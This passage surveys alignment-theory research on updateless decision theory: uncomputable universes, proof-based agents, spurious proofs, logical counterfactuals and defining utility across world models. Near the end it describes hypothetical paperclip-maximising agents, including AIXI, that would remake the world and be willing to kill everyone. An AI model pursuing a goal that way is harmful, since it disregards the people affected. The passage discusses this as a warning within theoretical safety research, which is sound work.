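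The first half of this reply changes the interpretation of the third toy sentence. If the standard axioms are consistent, they hold in some structures where C is true and in others where it is false. For an agent that cares about the whole class, there is no single fact about C to discover. The agent can instead give each kind of structure a weight according to how much it cares about it, and 0.6 becomes a threshold for a ratio of these weights. This works only for designers who are content with a class. It leaves the question open for those who believe that there is one true universe of sets and want the agent to care about that one.

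The second half removes the demand for a uniquely correct measure, in line with Dai's view that a world's probability is how much the agent cares about it. It also means that the designers must choose all the weights, even for structures they have never thought about. Nesov had hoped to avoid this by restricting preferences to programs. He gave up the restriction because an agent's goal might concern things other than programs, and translating such a goal into one about programs might require answers that no algorithm can supply in advance.

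### The alien artifact

The choice of weights determines whether an agent can care about a universe that no program computes. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, illustrated the problem with a story in which aliens tell Earth that some laws of physics are uncomputable, and offer to sell halting oracles, which are black boxes that solve the halting problem. Scientists test a free sample at one query per hour and find no errors. But the AI that protects Earth from fraud by aliens uses the universal prior, which gives halting oracles zero probability. It concludes that the sample has been right by chance, and forbids anyone to buy the boxes.

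An AI with this prior would have a better explanation than chance. Suppose the scientists have asked about the first 1,000 programs on a standard list. A short program can reproduce all the answers if it contains the number of those programs that halt. It runs all 1,000 side by side until that many have halted, then reports that the rest never will. The number takes 10 bits to write down, while a list of 1,000 chance results takes 1,000 bits. For a million answers, the number takes 20 bits. The program would take extremely long to run, but the universal prior ignores running time. A commenter on Dai's 2012 post reached a similar conclusion by arguing instead that the agent can learn the rule "programs that the box says will run forever do not halt", which a program can apply by reading the box's answers.

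So the universal prior works well for predicting what happens around such a box, but it causes a problem if an agent uses its probabilities as weights for how much to care about each universe. The prior gives zero probability to every individual history that no program can compute, so a universe with a real halting oracle gets no weight of its own.

Dai looked for a measure that gives weight to more structures. Giving the computer in the definition a halting oracle only moves the problem up a level, because the new machine still cannot solve some harder problems. He then tried measuring an object's complexity by its shortest description in the language of set theory. A halting oracle has a short description in that language, but a device that decides every sentence of set theory has no description, by Tarski's theorem, so it gets zero weight. A reply to the 2012 post argued that Tarski's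 result affects every language used to describe its own truths, so it seems unfair to blame a theory of induction. Dai accepted that the problem is wider, but he still wanted either a method that gives such devices some probability or a principled reason for giving them none.

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015), by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, represents possible universes as infinite sequences of bits, weights them by the universal prior, and shows how to define a utility function on them. In the comments, Dai objected that this leaves out uncomputable universes. Kosoy answered that the agent is itself computable, so it cannot evaluate such universes directly and can only reason about them by proving things in a formal theory.

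Kosoy illustrated this with an alien artifact that appears to be a halting oracle. We feed it a program, it answers "halts" or "runs forever", and we look for a proof either way from the standard axioms, ZFC. Suppose the answer agrees with the proof every time we find one. Kosoy prefers the hypothesis that the artifact gives whichever answer ZFC can prove to the natural conclusion that it is a halting oracle, because her hypothesis explains the same evidence and a program can implement it. Such a program would sometimes search forever, but she would rather allow universes that get stuck than universes that no program can compute.

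Dai changed the example to block this explanation. The artifact now always answers within a fixed time, and it gives sensible answers even where ZFC has none, for instance by agreeing with other plausible axioms. Kosoy said she would then assume it runs on a stronger theory than ZFC, perhaps a simple one that humans cannot formulate. Dai replied that any formal theory leaves some programs undecided, whereas this artifact always answers. With enough tests we could rule out every simple theory, and the oracle hypothesis should become increasingly likely, unless we gave it zero probability at the start.

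Kosoy first answered that we could never know which programs an unknown theory fails to decide. When Dai pressed her, she gave up that argument and claimed instead that every testable infinite sequence is computable. Here, a sequence x is testable if some program can read any sequence bit by bit and give it a running score that tends to 1 for x and to 0 for every other sequence. The answers of a halting oracle are not computable, so no program can test for them in this sense.

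She did not write out the proof, but it is short. After some step N, the score of x stays above 1/2. Every other sequence drops below 1/2 at some step after N, by which point the program has read only finitely many bits of that sequence. We can compute the first ten bits of x by running the scoring program on all possible opening strings and crossing out any that score below 1/2 at some step after N. Once the strings are long enough, all the remaining ones have the same first ten bits, which are the first ten bits of x.

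This is Kosoy's best argument, and it shows that no amount of evidence could make a computable agent certain that something is an oracle. But her test is strict, because the agent must distinguish the oracle from an impostor that gives one wrong answer, about a program nobody will ever ask about. Dai claimed only that the oracle hypothesis should become more probable relative to its simpler rivals. The theorem also doesn't show that an untestable hypothesis should have zero probability. If evidence can't determine that probability, it depends on the prior the designers choose.

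Dai's case is strongest here. An AI that starts with zero probability for uncomputable universes may be unable to correct that assumption if it is wrong. He noted that many mathematicians believe they are studying real things when they study uncomputable structures, and he wanted much stronger arguments before building the opposite view into an AI. Kosoy believes that only computable objects exist fundamentally and that the others are products of symbol manipulation. She shared Dai's concern but saw it as part of a wider problem. Human reasoning does not rest on a fixed set of formal assumptions, while an AI's reasoning apparently will, so something is lost whenever humans hand their reasoning over to an AI.

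They also disagreed about ordinary decisions. Kosoy doubted that anyone would ever produce a computable quantity that could rightly be called "the probability that P halts". Dai asked how an agent without such a probability could decide whether to start a search for fast solutions to hard problems that might never end. She answered that the agent needs to know only whether the search succeeds within some finite time, because a later success would not justify the effort. This follows from her condition on utility functions that, as a success comes later and later, its value must not stay above the value of no success at all. The logical inductor, published a year later, supplies a computable price for "P halts" on any given day. That weakens her general doubt, although the price may take longer than any computable bound to settle.

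### Wyeth's objections to caring about a multiverse

Kosoy and Dai disagree about how much of mathematics an agent should care about. Cole Wyeth doubts that it should care about a mathematical multiverse at all. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) gives three objections, and he considers the first the most important.

Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe that the multiverse is real. Agents consider many possible computations because this helps them succeed in the one real universe, and he suspects that believers have mistaken a feature of their own reasoning for a feature of the world. This objection weakens Tegmark's position, but it has less force against Dai, who claims only that we cannot rule the multiverse out. Wyeth says he cannot rule it out either. The objection also doesn't affect Dai's second reason, because a person can value a structure directly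 whether or not it exists. It does make the word "default" harder to justify, because the mere possibility that other structures exist is a reason to let the agent represent them but only a weak reason to give them much weight.

Wyeth also doubts that any practical agent could reason about the multiverse or form preferences over it. The three-sentence example shows that an agent can act on preferences about a small part of mathematics, including a part it cannot settle, because most of the terms cancel when it compares its options. But the doubt is well founded for a realistic agent, which would first have to find out which structures depend on its output. Nobody has shown how to do that with a reasonable amount of computation, and the same problem already arises with Dai's list of programs if the list is long.

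Finally, Wyeth expects agents that care about the multiverse to lose out locally to agents that care only about our universe, so the second kind are probably the ones to worry about. Whether this happens depends on how much the wider preferences disadvantage an agent in our universe. A preference about twin primes is no disadvantage if the agent can't act on it. In a single counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays after heads ends up poorer than a rival that refuses, and its reward exists only in another possible world. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent that pays soon becomes much richer than its rival in this universe. Wyeth's prediction is therefore most plausible when all the benefits are in structures that our universe does not contain. Even then, it is a prediction about which agents will prosper, so designers could accept it and still want an agent that cares about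 more than one universe.

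## Agents that control a mathematically fixed utility by proof

Dai left his agent's "mathematical intuition" unspecified. In 2010 the programmer Vladimir Slepnev replaced it with a search for proofs. Slepnev's agent needs no probabilities, and its goal is to make a given program return as large a number as possible. That program takes no input, so its code already determines the number. Slepnev, Vladimir Nesov and others then had to explain how an agent can control such a number, and how it can reason about choices it does not make.

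### Newcomb's problem as a program

Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes two programs that take no input and use no randomness. The agent, A(), returns a number that stands for an action. The world program, U(), calls A() and returns the agent's utility. A() has access to the source code of both programs.

His example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor sets out two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can no longer change what is in them. But if the predictor is reliable, agents that take both leave with $1,000, and agents that take only the second leave with $1,000,000.

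In the program, 1 means "take the second box" and 2 means "take both":

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

The first line of the body fills the first box. The second line is the prediction, which is perfect because the predictor runs the agent's own program. The third line adds up what the agent takes. If A() returns 1, the second box holds 1,000,000 and U() returns 1,000,000 + 0. If A() returns 2, the second box is empty and U() returns 0 + 1,000.

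The agent follows three steps:

1. Search all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "A() = a implies U() = u".
2. Pick the theorem with the largest u.
3. Return the a in that theorem.

The calculation above proves two such theorems, "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000". It uses only the source code of U(), so the proofs are short. The agent returns 1 and receives 1,000,000.

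The second theorem has a false premise, since A() returns 1. In standard logic, any implication with a false premise is true. "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000,000,000" is therefore also true, and an agent that proved it would take both boxes. But the agent can't find such a proof if its axioms prove only truths. If it found one, a billion would be the largest u, so it would return 2 and make the premise true. U() would then return 1,000, so the axioms would have proved a falsehood. In general, the agent takes the action in the theorem with the largest u, which makes that theorem's premise true, so it always receives that u.

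This does not guarantee that the agent finds the best action. If the length limit excludes the proof about the million dollars but allows the one about the thousand, the agent takes both boxes. A generous limit requires an enormous amount of computation. Searching through every text of 1,000 characters in a 50-character alphabet would mean checking about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts. Slepnev agreed that the method was completely impractical. He wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can still consider alternatives.

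### What it means to control a fixed number

Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) asks how anything can control U() when its code alone determines its output. We might say that the calls to A() are the input, but we can replace each call with the code of A(), which leaves one long program with no marked place for the agent. The predictor might also use different code:

```
def U2():
    box1 = 1000
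    box2 = 0 if Predictor() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

Here Predictor() is a differently written program that provably gives the same output as A(). Dai's "logical consequences" already covered this case. An agent that looked only for calls to A() would treat the contents of the second box as settled and take both boxes to gain an extra $1,000. Slepnev's agent can use the proof that the outputs are equal to derive the same two theorems as before. Nesov concludes that the agent should work out how the outcome depends on it from the definitions of U() and A(), and that the problem statement shouldn't specify this dependence.

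Nesov's answer to the puzzle depends on what the agent knows. The agent usually cannot compute what U() returns, and it does not know whether "A() = 1" is true until it decides. But it can make this sentence true by returning 1. The implications it has proved then determine what U() returns. The agent controls a number in this sense when the number's value follows from its decision, although the decision changes nothing in mathematics. Nesov calls this "ambient control", because the agent acts through every part of the program whose behaviour follows from its decision, wherever that part is.

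Whether the agent can control the number therefore depends on how the number is defined. The program "return 1000000" has the same output as U() in Newcomb's problem, but it gives the agent nothing to control.

A commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out that the argument shows only that the agent gets the payoff stated in the winning theorem, not that it would have got $1,000 if it had taken both boxes. The second claim has no clear meaning beyond the fact that the search found a certain theorem.

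### Preference as an axiomatic definition

Nesov then dropped the requirement that U be a program. Slepnev's agent proves things about U() and never needs to run it, so any precise definition of U is enough. Nesov starts with a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, or the set theory ZFC. He adds a symbol A for the action the agent actually takes and a symbol U for the utility it actually receives, with axioms that define each. Nesov calls the axioms that define U the agent's preference. The outcome can be a number, an infinite set or any other mathematical structure, as long as the agent can rank the possibilities.

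For example, designers could define U as 1 if program number A on a standard list runs forever, and 0 if it halts. No algorithm can compute this value for every program. But if program 7 just repeats one instruction forever, the agent can prove "A = 7 implies U = 1" and return 7.

Nesov's agent has to discover its utility function, which most decision theories include in the problem statement. He defines a utility function as a function F for which the agent can prove F(A) = U and can prove a definite value of F(X) for every possible action X. In Newcomb's problem, F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. The second condition excludes a function that gives "U, whatever it is" for every action and so cannot guide a choice. If two utility functions give different values for an action X, the agent can prove that it does not take X, because A = X would give U two different values. Once the agent has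 found F, it can discard the original definition of U, since F and the definition of A determine the same number.

Nesov also explains possible worlds in terms of the implications that the agent has proved, each of which describes a world made up of an action and its outcome. Newcomb's problem has a world with 1,000,000 and a world with 1,000. The world with 1,000 contradicts the definition of U, but the agent cannot derive the contradiction before it acts. Designers therefore need to define utility only for the actual world, because the alternatives follow from what the agent can and cannot prove.

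### Spurious proofs

The method works only if the agent does not prove too early which actions it will reject. The standard illustration is a choice between $5 and $10:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1: return 5
    return 10
```

Slepnev's original agent takes the $10 if its search is long enough to find the proof of "A() = 2 implies U() = 10". In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev shows how a valid proof can make an agent take the $5 if, to save time, it acts on the first proof it finds that some action is best. He credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem.

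The example uses Löb's theorem, which *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) states for PA. Under this theorem, PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only for sentences φ that it also proves. Here "provable" means provable in PA, and PA can express this because numbers can encode proofs. When φ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

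To prove this, suppose PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Using the same kind of self-reference as in Gödel's theorem, we can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then PA proves "if L is provable, then φ". It can also check the proof of L, so it proves that L is provable. Together these prove φ.
2. By our assumption about φ, if φ is provable, then φ. So if L is provable, then φ. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, and its conclusion is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
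3. PA can therefore prove that L is provable. Combined with L, this gives φ.

In Slepnev's example, a separate program called Q passes a proof to the agent. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is at least as good as the alternatives, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the agent solves the problem another way. Q searches for a proof of sentence X, "If the agent takes action 1, it gets $5, and if it does not, it gets at most $5."

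PA proves X, even though the second half of X seems false because the other action pays $10. To see why, suppose that X is provable. Q then finds a proof, and the agent checks it, takes action 1 and gets $5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is also true, because its premise is that the agent takes the other action, and it doesn't. PA can establish from the source code that if X is provable, then X is true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X. Q therefore finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5.

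A spurious proof is a valid proof that an action leads to a bad result, but the conclusion is true only because the agent does not take that action. Checking the proof more carefully would not help, since it contains no mistake.

Q is designed to cause this failure, but Slepnev shows that it could also happen by accident. Suppose the branch that returns 10 first runs a long calculation. This lengthens the natural proof that $10 is available but barely changes the length of the spurious proof, which ignores that branch. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same agent might take the better action because of a spurious proof.

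Probabilities do not solve the problem by themselves. A commenter on the 2010 post considered a world program that returns 1,000 if A() = 1 and 5 otherwise. Suppose the agent's probability function gives 99% to "A() = 1 implies U() = 1" and to "A() = 2 implies U() = 5". The agent then returns 2, and both sentences are true, the first because A() = 1 is false. If designers judged Dai's mathematical intuition only by how much probability it gives to false sentences, they would approve of this probability function.

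### Acting against proofs about oneself

Nesov's repair is a rule that makes the agent take any action that it proves it will not take. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), he gives the agent a halting oracle, which it uses to find out whether a sentence has a proof of any length. The agent then works as follows:

1. If the axioms prove "A() ≠ a" for some action a, return a.
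2. For every action a, find a u for which the axioms prove "A() = a implies U() = u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the largest u.

If the axioms prove only truths, the agent never acts on step 1, because a proof of "A() ≠ a" would make it return a, making the statement false. But the step still changes what the axioms can prove about the agent. In the choice between $5 and $10, the source code shows that A() = 2 implies U() = 10. If the axioms also proved that A() = 2 implies U() = 5, they would prove A() ≠ 2, and the agent would return 2 at step 1. So no such proof exists, and the agent takes the $10. Löb's theorem no longer applies to X because a proof of X would now make the agent take the $10, making X false.

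If the axioms prove an action optimal, the agent is guaranteed to return it. The agent needs a halting oracle, which no program can provide. It also fails to choose if any action lacks a provable utility, which often happens in games between agents with different programs or payoffs. Slepnev said he had no good solution for those cases.

A real computer can apply the rule only to proofs up to some length. If the axioms are sound, no proof within that limit shows that the agent will reject an action. Longer proofs exist, because a complete record of the agent's run proves what it returns, but that record is complete only after the agent has acted. The designers should set a higher limit for this search than for the search for implications, because a refutation that combines two conflicting implications is longer than either. Slepnev objects that any such limit is a "magic constant" that the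 world program does not determine.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, protect the agent by changing the order of the search. Their agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks every policy and returns the first one that PA proves leads to that outcome. Returning this policy makes the premise of the proved theorem true, so the agent gets the best outcome that PA can prove for any policy. If nothing is provable, it returns a default policy. This version also needs a halting oracle, to establish that no proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to build a practical program.

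But the definition fails for other programs. Suppose the policies High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and we use the procedure to find the best policy for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is worth 3. The procedure may therefore name Med as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent and, if not, how complex a program must be to count as one.

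### The version in provability logic

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses provability logic, where the symbol □ means "it is provable that", to study "modal agents", whose actions depend only on which of certain formulas are provable. A computer can work out the outcome for these agents without an oracle.

The method evaluates every sentence at level 0, level 1, level 2 and so on. At each level, □φ is true if φ is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □φ is true there, as if the axioms were inconsistent. Once a □φ becomes false, it stays false at all higher levels, so if an agent and its world use k such formulas, the values stop changing by level k. The final values describe what actually happens, and a sentence is provable if it is true at every level.

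Modal UDT is updateless decision theory expressed in this logic. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst, as in Soares and Fallenstein's procedure. In the choice between $5 and $10, it first checks □(A = 1 implies U = 10). This is true at level 0, so it takes action 1 and gets $5. At level 1 the formula is false because of that result, so it checks □(A = 2 implies U = 10), which is true because it did not take action 2 at level 0. It therefore takes action 2 and gets $10 at level 1 and every higher level.

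The method takes little computation, but it covers only problems we can state in terms of provability, and the agent can still choose badly. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 2 pays $5, while action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and nothing if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "A = 1 implies U = 10", and otherwise takes action 2. The table compares the two problems.

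| Level | Choice between $5 and $10 | Bet on the consistency of PA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A = 1, U = 5 | A = 1, U = 0 |
| 1 | A = 2, U = 10 | A = 2, U = 5 |
| 2 and above | A = 2, U = 10 | A = 2, U = 5 |

The agent takes the $5, although PA is consistent (as nearly all mathematicians believe) and action 1 would intuitively have paid $10. PA proves "A = 1 implies U = 0" because the statement is true at every level. The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where PA counts as inconsistent.

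A natural test for spurious proofs also fails on this example. In the discussion of Slepnev's oracle model, a reader suggested dismissing an implication if a refutation of its premise or a proof of its conclusion is shorter than the proof of the implication. Slepnev replied that one could change the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. In the bet on consistency, the test fails regardless of proof lengths. "A ≠ 1" is false at level 0 and "U = 0" is false at level 1, so PA proves neither, and the test accepts "A = 1 implies U = 0" as genuine.

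*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents the situation as a dilemma. An agent that accepts a proof about its own action risks relying on a spurious proof, while an agent willing to defy such a proof risks the "troll bridge" problem, in which a troll destroys a bridge if the agent crosses it and the agent's axioms are inconsistent. As in the bet on consistency, Löb's theorem can lead the agent to prove that crossing ends badly, so it doesn't cross even though the bridge is safe.

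### Agents that simulate their predictors

More computing power can also make a proof-based agent worse off. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game that Slepnev devised in 2011. A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human has heard that such agents are excellent predictors, expects this one to adapt, and writes 9. The agent proves this and writes 1, because 1 pays $1 and every other number pays nothing.

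The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is weaker than the agent. If the agent can run the predictor's program, it learns what is in the second box before it chooses, and can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. A predictor that cannot run the agent but can follow this argument leaves the second box empty.

The repairs for spurious proofs do not help, because the agent's proofs in these cases are not spurious, and the human does write 9. But the human chose 9 because of what they believed about the agent's algorithm, and might have written 5 against an agent known to insist on an equal split. The agent proves what the human will write by tracing the human's reasoning, then treats the result as fixed. An agent that knows enough to do this misses the dependence that Nesov wanted it to discover.

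### Conditionals with impossible premises

All these difficulties concern logical counterfactuals, such as "If A() had returned 2, U() would have returned 1,000." A() is a fixed program that returns 1, so the premise is mathematically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein call such sentences counterpossibles in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

On the standard philosophical account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where its premise holds. This works for "if it had rained, the match would have been cancelled". But mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so every conditional with an impossible premise comes out true, including "if A() had returned 2, U() would have returned a billion". Some philosophers add impossible worlds, where parts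 of logic or mathematics fail. They then have to say which parts fail in the impossible world most similar to ours. Soares and Fallenstein face the same question when they ask which laws of logic a program breaks if it returns something other than its output, and how this affects other programs.

One approach is to draw a graph with a node for the output of the agent's algorithm. To evaluate an action, we set the node to that action and follow the arrows. This handles Newcomb's problem if the same node has arrows to both the prediction and the choice. But nobody knows how to derive such a graph from a detailed physical description of the world, or how to draw the arrows for someone who predicts the agent from an imperfect model of it.

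The agent could instead use probabilities conditional on the action. These are undefined if the agent is certain not to take the action, and can mislead the agent if it is almost certain not to. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that takes the better of two actions only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on taking that action, the agent has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset, so the action looks expensive.

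A reader of Slepnev's oracle model suggested imagining a small chance that a random program replaces the agent. In Newcomb's problem, this works only if the replacement affects both the choice and the prediction. If the agent normally takes both boxes and the replacements are independent, then in the rare cases when it takes one box, the predictor has almost certainly still predicted two, so that box is empty. To link the replacements correctly, the designers would have to know which parts of the world are copies of the agent, and finding those copies was part of the original problem.

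*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* nevertheless concludes that the value an agent expects from an action should equal the value it expects conditional on taking that action. The essay accepts that the troll bridge is a serious problem for this view. It suggests that an agent could compute the two quantities separately, so that they agree in real situations and can differ in hypothetical ones like the troll bridge, but it does not construct such an agent.

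### Logical counterfactuals in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still defend the use of conditional probabilities, and Cole Wyeth's 2025 proposal to choose policies by evidential decision theory relies on them. Other recent work has made proof-based reasoning more precise, especially in games between programs that can read each other's source code.

The usual game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Levine describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let φ be the statement that both cooperate. If φ is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and therefore cooperates. PA can prove this implication, so φ is provable by Löb's theorem, and both cooperate. Acting on the proof makes its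 conclusion true, as with the spurious proof about the $5, but here both players benefit.

FairBot's search has no length limit. A version that searches proofs of up to k symbols also cooperates with its copy if k is large enough, but an explicit threshold would require a quantitative form of Löb's theorem. This would bound the length of the shortest proof of φ, given the length of a proof of "if φ is provable, then φ". Levine lists finding such a bound as an open problem. An explicit polynomial bound for a standard proof system would let designers calculate how much computation cooperation requires.

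*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) translates the theory of length-limited programs into Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It also determines the outcome of one pairing of programs that earlier researchers had left open. Some of its other results are conditional on the answers to unresolved questions about proof length.

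Game theorists can analyze these games without impossible premises. To check whether a player could do better, they replace its program with a different one, run the game again and compare the payoffs. In each run, every program returns the output that its code produces. An agent deciding what to do has only its own program, so it has to compare several outputs even though it will return only one of them. In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein wrote that no satisfactory theory of such comparisons existed, and no general theory has gained acceptance since.

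## Defining gliders, paperclips and people in every possible universe

In the toy program, the variable `clips` marks the paperclips, but in a program for a real universe, no label would mark the symbols that make up a paperclip. The designers also don't know which program to look at, since nobody has a complete theory of physics. They therefore have to translate a goal about things into a condition on symbols, and the condition has to work in programs they have never seen.

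### Translating a goal from an old model to a new one

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc imagines an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its first model is classical physics, where temperature depends on how atoms move, so the designers can define the goal in terms of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model. Atoms are not fundamental in this model and may not appear in it, so the agent can no longer evaluate its goal.

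A goal about sensor readings would avoid this crisis, because the readings keep the same form whatever the agent learns. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, predicts with the universal prior and maximises the reward it receives. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory, because designers care about changes in the world and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. The designers have defined a utility function on the states of the old model, O₀. He looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model, O₁, into a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The utility of a state of O₁ is then the expected utility under that distribution.

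De Blanc restricts the method to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state, and the state determines the probability of each observation. A good map lets each model simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in O₁, we translate the state into O₀, apply the action there, and translate the result back with a second map, φ⁻¹. The answer should match O₁'s direct prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. Both models should also predict the same observations. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are equal and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. A search program then looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

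He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs of the search produced the following map.

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
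| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 1/2 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The translated goal gives the fifth cell a utility of 1 and the others 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell, the new second cell would have a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5.

The fit is imperfect even here. If the agent moves right from the new second cell, it arrives in the third. But the prediction through the old model gives the third cell a probability of only 28% and the fourth 72%, because four states cannot separately represent five positions.

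This example is easy because the two corridors are nearly identical and the agent can see the right-hand end in both. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also does not cover continuous models or an agent that receives new sensors. A quantum model of a heated room has far more states than a corridor and differs from the classical model by much more than one cell.

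De Blanc expects designers to define a utility function on one model they understand. A program would translate that function to all the other models before anyone switches the agent on, so that the agent has a utility for every state of every model it might come to believe. Slepnev and Kosoy tried to write such a function directly.

### Raising the probability of a string

Slepnev's 2011 proposal, *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, uses the fact that the universal prior is itself a mathematical object, and does not require anyone to find paperclips in a physics program. The prior is defined in terms of all programs, including those that contain the agent, and nobody knows all of the prior's values. An updateless agent can therefore try to control the prior, just as it controls the number that a world program returns.

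The designers choose a bit string that describes the shape of a paperclip, tell the agent to maximise the string's probability under the universal prior, and connect the agent's output to the internet. This probability is the chance that a random program prints the string. Some programs simulate our universe and print what they find at a certain place. The agent runs inside these simulations, so it can change what they print. Slepnev expects it to remake our world to look like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible.

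A rough calculation shows why the agent would want so many copies. Suppose the string is 1,000 bits long and has no shorter description. The program that contains the string and prints it contributes about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the string's probability, and the agent cannot change that. Suppose another program needs 300 bits to simulate our physics and read out a string, plus n bits for the address to read from. There are 2ⁿ addresses, each with a weight of 2⁻⁽³⁰⁰⁺ⁿ⁾. If the agent puts the string at half of them, the simulations contribute 2ⁿ⁻¹ × 2⁻⁽³⁰⁰⁺ⁿ⁾ = 2⁻³⁰¹, which is vastly more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

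Slepnev compares this agent to AIXI because both would be willing to kill everyone. But his agent knows it is part of the simulated world, so it probably would not take its own processor apart for silicon. It can also have goals that cannot be expressed as a weighted sum over universes. For example, to keep paperclips and staples in balance, designers could ask it to minimise |P(A) − P(B)|, where A describes a paperclip, B describes a staple and P is the universal prior.

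Slepnev warned against using the idea. He feared that well-meaning designers might work out which descriptions of the brain correspond to happiness and tell an AI to make those descriptions more probable. He thought this could work, and might even turn out better than an AI with no regard for people. But he thought humanity would still lose many of the things it values.

A commenter objected that a string stored in a computer's memory looks nothing like a description of the matter that stores it, which would be a quantum wave function for a huge number of particles. Slepnev's proposal needs a short program that turns this description into the string, and another participant said one existed. The first commenter strongly doubted it, and suggested that finding and interpreting the memory could take more data than specifying both the universe and the string. As a test, he proposed running a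 computer built inside Conway's Game of Life for a while, then trying to read its memory with an ordinary file editor. The other participant conceded that his claim held only for a universe that contains only the memory, which is not a useful case.

The objection does not make the agent harmless. If reading the memory takes another 900 bits, the simulations contribute only 2⁻¹²⁰¹ in the calculation above, less than the program that simply prints the string. But the agent cannot influence that program, so it still does whatever raises the simulations' contribution. The difficulty does affect what the agent builds, because it favours any arrangement of matter that short programs read as the chosen string, which could be a field of magnetic dots with no bent wire. Slepnev's goal specifies a string exactly, but it refers to paperclips only if the simplest ways of reading the world turn them into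 that string.

### The glider maximiser

Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* defines a pattern instead of a single string. Her example is an agent in the Game of Life, a grid where each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. A glider is a small pattern of live cells that moves diagonally across the grid, and the agent's goal is to have as many gliders as possible in the region it can influence.

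Kosoy wants an agent that looks for instances of the Game of Life in whatever universe it is in and maximises the gliders there. An agent that knew it lived in the game could count the gliders at each step, but hers does not assume this. She represents every possible universe as an infinite sequence of bits. An encoding f matches each sequence with a history of the grid, which lists the state of every cell in the region at every step. The simplest encoding assigns bits to the cells in a fixed order, with 1 for live and 0 for dead. The histories do not have to follow the rules of the game, so every sequence corresponds to some history.

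In simplified notation, the utility of a sequence x is

U(x) = Σ βᵗ × (gₜ − α × bₜ)

The sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. gₜ is the number of gliders at step t among cells that obey the rules, and bₜ is the number of cells that break them. For instance, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours breaks the rules if it is still dead at the next step, which subtracts α points from the score. The discount β, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

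The discount keeps the total finite. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so an agent that starts from a single cell can affect 9 cells after one step, 25 after two and (2t + 1)² after t. With β = 0.9, the discounted number of cells over all time is 7,210, so the penalty never exceeds 7,210α. In a sequence of random bits, each cell has a 1/2 chance of breaking the rules, so the expected penalty is 3,605α. The few gliders that appear by chance add very little utility.

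The agent weights the sequences by the universal prior and uses UDT to choose a policy:

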